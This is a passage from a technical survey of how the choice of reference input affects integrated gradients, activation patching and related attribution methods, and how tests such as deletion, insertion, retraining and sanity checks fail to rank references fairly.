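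Later results with transformers were worse. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the integrated gradients scores for a question-answering example, and suggested that a zero reference may not suit word embeddings.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested this on texts where they knew which tokens mattered most. They added artificial tokens to part of the training data, and these tokens determined the label. In the simplest case, a single token determined it. In the others, a token did so only if a second one was present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens. Models trained on this data correctly classified almost every test text containing such tokens, while models trained without them did no better than chance, so the artificial tokens had to be the most important ones.

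The table shows precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were artificial, averaged over three kinds of shortcut and three datasets. BERT is a transformer from 2018, and the LSTM is an older recurrent network. The LSTM has no mask token, so its second figure is for the unknown-word token.

| Method and reference | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero vector | 0.44 | 0.88 |
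| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word token | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, padding token | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Length of the plain gradient | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The choice of reference mattered a great deal for BERT but hardly at all for the LSTM, where zero did slightly better than the alternatives. Even the best reference for BERT did far worse than the length of the plain gradient, which uses no reference. These results are for attributions of the raw class score. When Bastings and colleagues attributed BERT's probability instead, precision with the mask token as the reference fell to 0.43.

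With the zero vector as the reference, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine tests, whether with 100 steps or 1,000. Layer normalisation may be the reason. Early on, BERT takes each token's vector, subtracts the mean of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 3) and (0.5, 1.5) both become (−1, 1). If the method shrinks the vector that enters this operation, the output stays the same until the vector is very close to zero, then changes abruptly. No realistic number of steps would sample that change, and both methods would rank the tokens by little more than numerical residue.

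### Padding and mask tokens

Padding tokens fill short texts up to a common length. Software normally makes the model ignore them, so training doesn't teach it that padding means a missing word. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that an untrained padding vector could lie close to some word by accident, and the explanation would then compare the text with that word.

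BERT was trained to predict words that had been replaced by a mask token, so the token has stood in for every kind of word. It therefore represents an unknown word rather than the absence of a word. BERT can also predict a masked word from its neighbours, much as an infilling model restores part of a photograph, but not when every word is masked.

In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) checked whether mask or padding tokens give an output near zero. With a reference of 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for mask tokens and 0.80 for padding tokens. With 100 tokens, the outputs were 0.07 and 1.12. With a single token, they were nearly equal at 1.36 and 1.40, so the mask token gives an output near zero only in longer texts. Sinha Roy and Kundu suspect that training had altered the padding vector, while Enguehard assumes that it had not.

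Enguehard compared the two tokens on three transformers (BERT, the smaller DistilBERT and the retrained RoBERTa) and three collections of film reviews. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the highest-ranked 20% of the words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words, so lower is better. The results below are averaged over the nine combinations of model and collection, and the last two methods are variants for text.

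| Method | Comprehensiveness, padding | Comprehensiveness, mask | Sufficiency, padding | Sufficiency, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Using the mask token instead of the padding token as the reference doubled the comprehensiveness of ordinary integrated gradients. Gradient times input, which uses neither token, scored almost the same in both sets of tests (0.086 and 0.085), so the gain comes from the reference. Enguehard also reports a third measure, log-odds, but it changed between the two sets even for gradient times input. The test itself probably changed along with the reference, so the log-odds figures are not comparable.

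Many current language models predict the next token and have no mask token. For these models, Enguehard suggests padding as the reference, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zero. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that such models never learned to treat either one as missing information. It uses the mask token of a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position. This training is a good reason to trust the mask token as a reference. The paper also describes the path from the reference to the input as consisting of states the model was trained on, which is doubtful. Tokens are either masked or present during training, so this model, like any other, was not trained on the points in between.

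### A path that stays near real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, keep the padding token as the reference but bend the path towards real words. Starting from the word being explained, their method works back to the reference:

1. Look up the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor, preferring a word that step 3 will change little.
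3. Adjust the anchor so that each number in its embedding lies between the word's value and the reference value. The result is the next point on the path.
4. Continue from the anchor until the path has enough points.

Suppose the word is (4, 2), the reference is (0, 0) and the anchor is (3, 5). The method keeps the 3 because it lies between 0 and 4, but replaces the 5, which is not between 0 and 2, with a value slightly below the word's own 2. For a path of ten points, that value is 1.8, so the new point is (3, 1.8). The method again calculates the scores by multiplying gradient by change and adding up the results along the path.

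Sanyal and Ren also measured the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest real word. For DistilBERT on short review sentences, this distance was 0.34 on the straight line and 0.23 with their method. Their method did better than integrated gradients in eight of nine settings across models and datasets. People who ranked the explanations of 100 sentences also preferred it, although they could judge only whether an explanation seemed to justify the prediction.

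It is less clear that staying near real words caused the improvement. The correlation between distance and log-odds averaged 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. In several settings, it can be reproduced from the three published averages for integrated gradients and the two versions of the new method, so each correlation seems to rest on three points. Choosing the anchors at random from the vocabulary worked nearly as well as the best version. On long reviews, where a lower log-odds score is better, random anchors scored −0.83, compared with −0.88 for the best version and −0.45 for integrated gradients.

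Enguehard's results are harder to reconcile with the idea. The discretized path did better than the straight line when the reference was the padding token, as Sanyal and Ren had found, but the straight line did clearly better with the mask token. The discretized path may therefore have been compensating for a poor reference.

Sinha Roy and Kundu place evenly spaced points on the straight line, look for a real word near each one, and use the mask token. They report better results than both earlier methods in almost every test. However, their figures for integrated gradients on short reviews are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding, so the comparison changes both the path and the token. In Enguehard's tests, the straight line with the mask token had higher comprehensiveness than Sinha Roy and Kundu report for their method on every model and dataset the two papers share, such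 as 0.45 against 0.39 for DistilBERT on short reviews. The test conditions may have differed, but these results give little sign that the new path improves on changing the token alone.

The bent paths are also harder to integrate. For DistilBERT on short reviews, Sanyal and Ren report that the total of the scores differed from the change in output by about 5%. Sinha Roy and Kundu found a median error of 33% for the same method, model and dataset, and 25% for their own method.

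### One word at a time

Enguehard's objection to the straight line is that it changes the meaning of the whole sentence at once. Sequential integrated gradients gives each word its own reference, the original sentence with only that word masked. If $\bar x^{\,i}$ is the sentence with word *i* masked, the score of number *j* in that word's embedding is

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar x_{ij})\times\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar x^{\,i} + \alpha(x - \bar x^{\,i})\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha .$$

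The method adds up these scores for each word and divides all the words' totals by a common factor. It had the best averages in both sets of tests, and changing the token had little effect on its results. But it needs a separate path for every word. Explaining BERT's predictions for 2,000 long reviews took about five days on a single graphics processor.

Most of that work is unnecessary if the user wants only word scores. By completeness, the total for word *i* before the division is

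$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar x^{\,i}),$$

which is simply the fall in output when the word is masked. Anyone can compute it without gradients by running the model once on the sentence and once with each word masked. For a sentence of 25 words, that is 26 runs instead of 1,250 gradients at the 50 steps Enguehard used. When he cut the steps to 10, comprehensiveness for BERT fell from 0.39 to 0.37, which suggests that the integral was only adding numerical error to a number he could have had exactly.

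The method therefore has the weakness of removing features one at a time. If either "superb" or "wonderful" would be enough to make a review positive, both score zero. The sequential scores also do not add up to the change in the model's output between the fully masked sentence and the original, as Enguehard notes.

He also says that the method fails to preserve symmetry, but his example does not show this. If two words are identical and swapping them never changes the output, masking either one has the same effect, so their scores are equal.

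### References inside the network

Researchers often want to know which internal parts of a transformer produced an output. To test a part, such as an attention head (which moves information between token positions), they replace its activation with a reference activation and measure how the output changes. This is called ablation, or activation patching if the replacement comes from another run of the model.

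Zero is the simplest reference activation, but inside a network it rarely represents the absence of information. Suppose a head's output is 5.2 on one prompt, averages 5 over all prompts, and adds directly to the model's score. Setting it to zero lowers the score by 5.2. Nearly all of that drop comes from removing the head's average output, which acts much like a bias term that was present when later layers were trained. Setting the output to its average instead lowers the score by 0.2, which is the part specific to this prompt.

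Using a contrasting prompt as the reference gives a narrower comparison. To find where a model retrieves a country's capital, one can run it on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then replace an activation from the first run with the corresponding one from the second. This preserves whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city, so a component that only detects the type of question receives no attribution. References generally miss features they share with the input, but here that is usually intended.

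In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson choose the constant by optimisation. If $F_a$ is the model with the part's activation fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how badly the model does, the reference activation is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(F_a(X))\big],$$

where the average runs over prompts *X*. The part's importance is the loss that remains even with this best constant. Their reason is that a badly chosen constant does two things: it removes the information that the part carried, and it feeds misleading values to later layers.

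Mean ablation and optimal ablation can assign very different importance to the same part of a model. Suppose an activation is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the next layer squares it. The result is always 1. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average, 0, which changes the result to 0 and makes the part look important. Optimal ablation can replace it with 1, which leaves the result unchanged, so the part gets an importance of zero.

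The optimal constant can never do worse than zero or the average on the data used to fit it. Like the optimised input references, it depends on the model, but the same constant is used for all prompts, so it cannot be tailored to one input. Using it measures how important a part is for a task but does not explain individual predictions.

### Attribution patching

Patching every part separately takes a run of the model for each one. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass. If a part has the activation *a* on the original prompt and *a′* on the contrasting one, the estimated change in output is

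$$(a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a},$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. Apart from the sign, this is integrated gradients with a single step, using *a′* as the reference.

Like any method that uses a single gradient, it fails under saturation. For 1 − ReLU(1 − *a*) with *a* = 2 and *a′* = 0, it predicts no change, although patching lowers the output from 1 to 0. Averaging the gradient over five evenly spaced points gives an estimated drop of 0.8.

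In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used this remedy to score the connections between a model's parts. They move the input embeddings in a straight line from the contrasting prompt to the original, average the gradients inside the network along the way, and multiply by the difference in activation. They found that the connections this method selected reproduced the model's behaviour better than those selected with a single gradient. The internal activations generally do not move in a straight line when the embeddings do, so the internal scores need not satisfy completeness. The embeddings halfway between two prompts also match no words.

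*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) deals with saturation and cancellation separately. Saturation is severe in attention, where a function called softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens whose scores differ by 8, the first gets a weight of 0.9997, and the slope is only 0.0003. If the contrasting prompt reverses the difference to −8, the weight falls by 0.999, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.005. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched values and uses gradients only for the rest of the network.

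Cancellation occurs when a part raises the output directly but lowers it through a later layer. If the two contributions to the gradient are +1 and −1, the estimate is zero, and a small error in either one could hide a real effect. AtP\* repeats the backward pass several times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer responsible for the −1 leaves +1, so the part gets a nonzero score. This requires more backward passes, and the scores no longer show whether a part raises or lowers the output, so they are better suited to choosing which parts to patch properly than to dividing an output among the parts.

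### Two proposals from 2026

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* argues that the input alone should determine the reference, with no check that the output is near zero. Its main example is a transformer that finds objects in photographs and outputs the coordinates of a box around each one. Given a black image, the network still outputs boxes, and a coordinate of zero only means the edge of the picture. So a near-zero output is a poor requirement for coordinates, as it was for temperatures in degrees Celsius.

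The paper extends the idea to inner layers by running the network on the reference input *x′* and using the resulting activations *A′* as the layer's reference. An all-zero activation, which some methods use implicitly, may not correspond to any input. The method then follows a straight line from *A′* to the actual activations *A*, so the layer's scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*). Computing the reference activations from an input is sensible, and it is close to what researchers already do when they take activations from a contrasting prompt.

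The evidence for it is weak. The paper's only measure of an explanation is how closely the scores add up to the change in output. On 1,194 photographs, the reported error for the class probability was 0.98 for an older one-step method, 0.27 for the new method at an early layer and 0.03 at a later one. The comparison is not strictly fair, as the paper acknowledges, because the older method has a different reference. An error of 0.27 is also large for a quantity between 0 and 1. More fundamentally, completeness holds for any reference, so a small error is not evidence that one reference is better than another. All the experiments used a black image as the reference, and none involved text.

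In their follow-up paper, *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, Cui and Fan (2026) first examine a popular method that weights a transformer's attention by its gradients and multiplies the results across layers. They show that the weighted values are usually so small that their products contribute little to the result. Across 5,000 photographs the values averaged 0.00002, and adding up the layers instead gave nearly the same result in a perturbation test. This part of the paper is well supported.

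Their own proposal concerns transformers with a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches of an image and produces the prediction. In deeper layers, integrated gradients gives the class token credit for information that came from the patches. Cui and Fan therefore compute the scores at the input of every attention block and add them up for each patch:

$$\mathrm{CAH}_i = \sum_{l=0}^{L} \mathrm{IG}_i^{(l)} .$$

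They offer only example pictures, which they describe as a demonstration, and again accept numerical error as the sole measure of quality. The sum also depends on which block moves a patch's information to the class token. Suppose two patches each contribute 1 to the output of a network with three attention blocks. The first patch's information reaches the class token in the first block, and the second patch's in the last. The first patch gets credit at one block and scores 1, while the second gets credit at all three and scores 3. At the input of the first block, the class token is the same for every image, so it equals its reference value and scores zero. Integrated gradients computed there already divides the whole change in output among the patches, giving each of them 1.

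## Testing whether one reference is better than another

The completeness check cannot rank references, because every reference passes it. A direct test would compare the attribution scores with the true ones, but nobody knows the true scores for a large network. Even for the product $x_1x_2$, where the whole formula is known, the output can be divided between the inputs in several valid ways, each answering a different question. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, most of which themselves use a reference value.

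### A map that looks right

The simplest test is to look at the explanation and see whether it highlights the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates the danger with altered MNIST digits. A patch in the top left corner of each image has the brightness

$$255 \times \frac{y}{9},$$

where *y* is the digit, so the patch is black for a 0 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images classified more than 99% of them correctly.

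The article compares two maps for this network. One comes from an edge detector with some smoothing, which doesn't use the network and produces a neat outline of the digit. The other comes from expected gradients with the training images as references, and it highlights the corner. The outline is wrong, although most people would prefer it. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

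Tests that measure agreement with regions marked by people, as in the medical comparison by Geiger and colleagues, have the same weakness.

### Removing features and watching the output

An ablation test avoids human judgement by replacing the highest-ranked features and measuring how far the output falls. The deletion score repeats this for every number of removed features. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after the test has replaced the *k* highest-ranked features, then

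$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} F\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

A lower score is better because it means the output fell early. The insertion score works in the opposite direction, starting from an image made entirely of replacement values, so a higher score is better. Many papers divide both sums by the number of steps.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* ran an ablation test on 1,000 correctly classified photographs with the network Inception V4. It compared the references described in the article, using 500 samples per explanation, and included a random ranking as a control. The test replaced pixels with either the mean or their values in a blurred copy of the photograph.

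References drawn from the training images and from uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The article raises the possibility that the noise reference would likewise do better in a test that replaces pixels with noise, but leaves that experiment for future work.

Removing single pixels is also a weak intervention, since a pixel's neighbours reveal much of its value. The article's second version of the test therefore removes a box around each map's centre of mass. All the references then did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map. Objects in photographs tend to be near the centre, so even a random map puts the box in roughly the right place.

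### The test has a reference of its own

A linear model shows why the blurred reference might do well in a blurring test. Replacing feature *i* with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i - r_i),$$

which is exactly the score that integrated gradients gives the feature with *r* as the reference. The deletion score is lowest when the largest drops come first. On a linear model, integrated gradients therefore gets the best possible deletion score if its reference matches the test's replacement values.

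For example, the output 2*a* + *b* is 7 at the input (2, 3). The table gives the deletion score for both orders of removal.

| Replacement values | Remove *a* first | Remove *b* first |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 4 |
| (1.5, 1) | 10 | 9 |

With the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives *a* a score of 4 and *b* a score of 3, so the test removes *a* first, and this reference does better in the first row. With the reference (1.5, 1), the scores are 1 and 2, so the test removes *b* first, and this reference does better in the second row. The tester has to choose the replacement values before comparing the references, and that choice determines which reference does better.

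*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument about whole attribution methods. They prove that for linear models, if the test replaces pixels with zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero reference, and two methods that hide parts of the image give the best possible rankings. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, they find that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best.

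The second proof seems to have its sign reversed. Adding positive noise to a pixel with a positive coefficient raises the output, so the deletion score is lowest when the pixels with the most negative coefficients are perturbed first. The conclusion that the best method changes still holds, because adding noise changes the output by the coefficient times the noise, whatever the pixel's value, while the effect of replacing a pixel with zero depends on that value.

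Picard and colleagues computed 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50's predictions on ImageNet and calculated their deletion scores using eleven kinds of replacement for the deleted pixels. These included zero, a random colour, two kinds of noise, mean and median colours, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The ranking of methods changed greatly with the replacement. The same happened with another 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer, scored using nine replacements.

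### Off-distribution inputs in the test

On the ResNet50, the ranking by insertion score was much more stable. Picard and colleagues doubt that this stability is an advantage. They measured how unusual each partly replaced image was to the network by its distance, in the network's internal representation, from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from in-distribution images.

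Their explanation is that insertion starts from an image very unlike the network's training data and gives the best score to whichever method makes the image resemble that data fastest. The same methods could then win with every replacement, even if they didn't identify the pixels that mattered in the original photograph. The insertion ranking was less stable on the transformer.

Replacements that removed more information, as measured by the fall in the network's raw class scores, had the drawback of making the images more unusual. Several replacements did not remove the information fully. The network still confidently predicted a class in most cases when given an image made up only of replacement values.

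Infilling models would make the images more realistic, but they can put back the evidence the test is meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. An accurate explanation highlights the snow, the test removes it, and the infilling model fills the gap with new snow. If an explanation wrongly highlights the dog, the test removes the dog and the infilling model replaces it with more snow.

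Their own solution is a replacement image that depends on the network but not on the photograph. Let *h* compute the activations that enter the final layer, and let *T* turn a set of frequencies into an image. The method keeps the strength *r* of each frequency at its average over the dataset and searches for the phases φ, which determine where the patterns fall:

$$\min_{\varphi}\ \big\lVert h\big(T(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

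If the search reaches zero, the final layer receives no information and outputs only its biases. This technique comes from feature visualisation, which normally searches for images that strongly activate part of a network. The resulting image removed more information than the existing replacements and stayed closer to the training data by the same distance measure.

The second half of that result follows partly from the search itself, which pushes the activations towards zero and so makes the distance to the nearest training image about the size of the smallest training activations. An image can be close in this sense without resembling a photograph, as with the references that other methods optimise against the model. The image also differed greatly from one network to another, so the test is not the same for different networks. A better trade-off does not show that the resulting ranking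 of attribution methods is correct.

### Three references and three path methods

Most comparisons of path methods use a single reference. The scores given earlier for black and mean-colour references come from an appendix to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, which also tests a blurred copy and Guided Integrated Gradients. The full table gives insertion minus deletion scores for a ResNet18 on 500 photographs, so higher is better.

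| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral method outperforms the others when the reference is zero or blurring, but Guided Integrated Gradients does so when the reference is the mean. The best reference also differs by method. It is blurring for integrated gradients, the mean for Guided Integrated Gradients, and zero for the spectral method. Recommending blurring would therefore improve one method's results and slightly worsen another's.

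The path matters much less with some references than with others. The three methods differ by at most 0.026 with the blurred copy, but by up to 0.189 with zero. The paper's main comparison gives all three methods a black reference, which is the best reference for the spectral method and the worst for the other two.

The paper points out that the spectral method has the highest average over the three references and varies least among them. That is useful if nobody knows which reference to choose, but it is weaker evidence about which reference is right, since a test that replaces pixels in another way might favour a different one.

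Taking the difference between insertion and deletion does not remove this problem. The paper says the difference cancels biases from altering the image, and Blücher and colleagues proposed the same difference in 2024 as a more stable measure. But when Picard and colleagues computed it for twelve attribution methods with ten replacements, the ranking of the methods still depended on the replacement. They suggest the earlier tests looked stable because those tests included only replacements that remove little information.

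### Retraining the model

When accuracy falls in an ablation test, the removed features may have been important, or the network may simply be reacting badly to images with holes in them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separate these causes by training a new network. Their test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

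1. Explain every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on images with pixels removed in this way, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removal took away useful information. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each fraction of pixels removed, because accuracy varies between training runs.

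They first checked the test on artificial data where they knew which features were informative. When a ranking put those features last, accuracy after retraining stayed level until the test had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

However, the new network may get the missing information from features that the original network did not use, as with the overlapping features in the particle-physics study. Hooker and colleagues note that if several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. An explanation that correctly identifies the one feature the original network used would then look worthless.

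*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested integrated gradients on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 by removing pixels in the order the method ranked them and retraining a network. Accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Deep SHAP did no better. These results may reflect the redundancy of photographs more than the quality of the explanations, because when the removed pixels are scattered, a new network can often infer them from their neighbours.

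Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show how much the pattern of removed pixels matters in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They removed pixels from photographs of 200 bird species without using any explanation. One version removed random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
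|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| One random rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

Under this test, the rectangle counts as a far better explanation, although neither version contains information about the network. Maps with compact highlighted areas therefore have an advantage over speckled ones.

Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps slightly before running the test. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, since it uses only the map, but it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels. Among the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy. The 2021 paper had found the same effect on a smaller scale, when smoothing its maps brought their results level with those of two methods that produce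 smooth maps.

This bias matters when comparing references, because a single noisy reference tends to give speckled scores, while averaging over many references smooths them. If the averaged version scores better in a retraining test, the reason may be that its map is smoother, not that it better describes what the network does. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the results, which would help readers judge this.

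The new network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If a method removes exactly the pixels that make up a bird, the hole has the shape of a bird. The new network may then recognise the species from the outline, so the method scores poorly even though it found the right pixels.

A later variant, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills the holes so that their shape is harder to see. Smooth maps still tend to score better under ROAD, and blurring the maps improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons. Spectral Integrated Gradients did best among the path methods in both a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 and a ROAD test on ImageNet. Its maps are cleaner than those from the other path methods, so smoothness may explain some of its lead.

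*GANMEX* (2020) used retraining to compare references. For each photograph, it generated a counterfactual image from another class and used it as the reference to identify the pixels that distinguish the two classes. For every pair of classes, it then removed those pixels and trained a classifier to tell the pair apart. Accuracy fell more when the pixels were chosen with generated counterfactuals than with an all-zero reference or expected gradients. Combining the counterfactuals with occlusion, which hides parts of the image and needs no gradients, gave the best result.

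This result is evidence that counterfactuals find pixels that separate the classes, as intended. It is weaker evidence about the original classifier, as with any test that uses retraining. The choice of pixels to remove also depended on each photograph's true class, so the shape of the removed areas could have revealed the label.

### Randomising the model's parameters

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It compares a trained network's attribution maps with those from the same network after its weights are replaced with random numbers. If the maps look alike, the method is probably responding to the input rather than the network, as an edge detector does.

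An attribution method can fail a check even when its map is correct. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* constructs a second version of MNIST, in which noise scattered over each image has a brightness that encodes the digit. Expected gradients gave matching maps for a network that had learned to classify more than 99% of the images correctly from the noise and for one with random weights that did no better than guessing. The trained network's map correctly looked like noise because the network used the scattered pixels.

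The reference also affects how similar the maps from the trained and random networks can be, because the difference between the input and the reference does not depend on the weights. With a black reference, a black background scores zero for both networks, which alone makes their maps agree over much of the image. With a blurred reference, both maps favour edges. A reference may therefore do worse in the check only because it adds more of the input's outline to the map. Passing the check shows little more than that the weights had some influence, which is a low standard for choosing between two references.

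### Planting the answer

Planting a feature in the data, as with the altered MNIST digits, may be a better test because the tester then knows which feature the model should be using. Bastings and colleagues planted artificial tokens in text, and Geiger and colleagues planted tumour-shaped objects in brain scans.

The corner patch shows how such a test can reveal a bad reference. With an all-black reference, the patch on a 0 equals its reference value and scores zero, although the network depends on it. With an all-white reference, the same happens to the patch on a 9. If all ten digits are equally common, the mean brightness of the patch is 127.5, which matches no digit's patch exactly but is only 14 levels away from the patches on a 4 and a 5, so these would differ little from the reference. References drawn from the training images avoid the problem for every digit, because about nine in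 ten of them have a different patch from the image being explained.

Planted features have limits too. The experimenter has to confirm that the network uses the planted feature, for example by removing it, and even then knows only where the credit should go, not how much. As with regions marked by experts, a reference that is identical to the input except that it lacks the planted feature will get a perfect result by construction. A planted feature that determines the label is also much simpler than the evidence in most photographs, so a reference that works well on this test may still do badly elsewhere.

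### What completeness and linearity cannot guarantee

All these tests assume that some reference would make the scores informative about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some common uses there may be no such guarantee. The paper, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, covers integrated gradients and methods based on Shapley values. Its main theorem has four conditions:

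- The method is complete and linear.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks qualify, but linear models do not.
- The user wants to infer how the model behaves around the input, for instance whether raising a feature would raise the output.
- Success means being right for every model in the class, so the worst case counts.

Under these conditions, a user who relies on the scores can do no better than random guessing.

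A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the input is 1, the reference is 0, and the user wants to know what would happen if the feature rose to 1.25.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.25 | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2*x* − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2*x* − 4 ReLU(*x* − 0.75) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |

Every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in all three models, but the output rises in the first, stays the same in the second and falls in the third. Suppose the user sees the score of 1 and guesses "rise" with probability *p* and "fall" otherwise. The guess is right for the first model with probability *p* and for the third with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone guessing without the score. The argument extends to many features because one can add such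 functions together and, by linearity, the scores of a sum of models are the sums of their scores.

The plain gradient is not complete, and it distinguishes all three models. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that it can succeed for questions about a very small neighbourhood of the input. It is less reliable over a wider range, because the output may change direction just beyond the point where the gradient is calculated.

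The worst case may be rare, however. The third model peaks shortly before the input and then falls, and trained networks may seldom do this along the features people care about. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a method without one can still be right most of the time. Finding out how often it is right requires experiments such as the tests above.

A second objection is that the scores were never meant to answer this question. A score of 1 means that the output is 1 higher at the input than at the reference, which is true of all three models. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it does not help users who read a positive score as advice to raise or lower a feature, as Morasso and colleagues hoped to do with brain measurements.

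The example also depends on the reference lying outside the range that the question is about. If the reference is 1.25 instead of 0, the scores are −0.25, 0 and 0.5, and the user can tell from them what raising the feature would do in each model. But with one feature, each score is just the difference between the model's outputs on two inputs, so the user could have computed it without an attribution method. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task concretely first, and they find that repeatedly evaluating the model on relevant inputs can then work better than more complex attribution methods.
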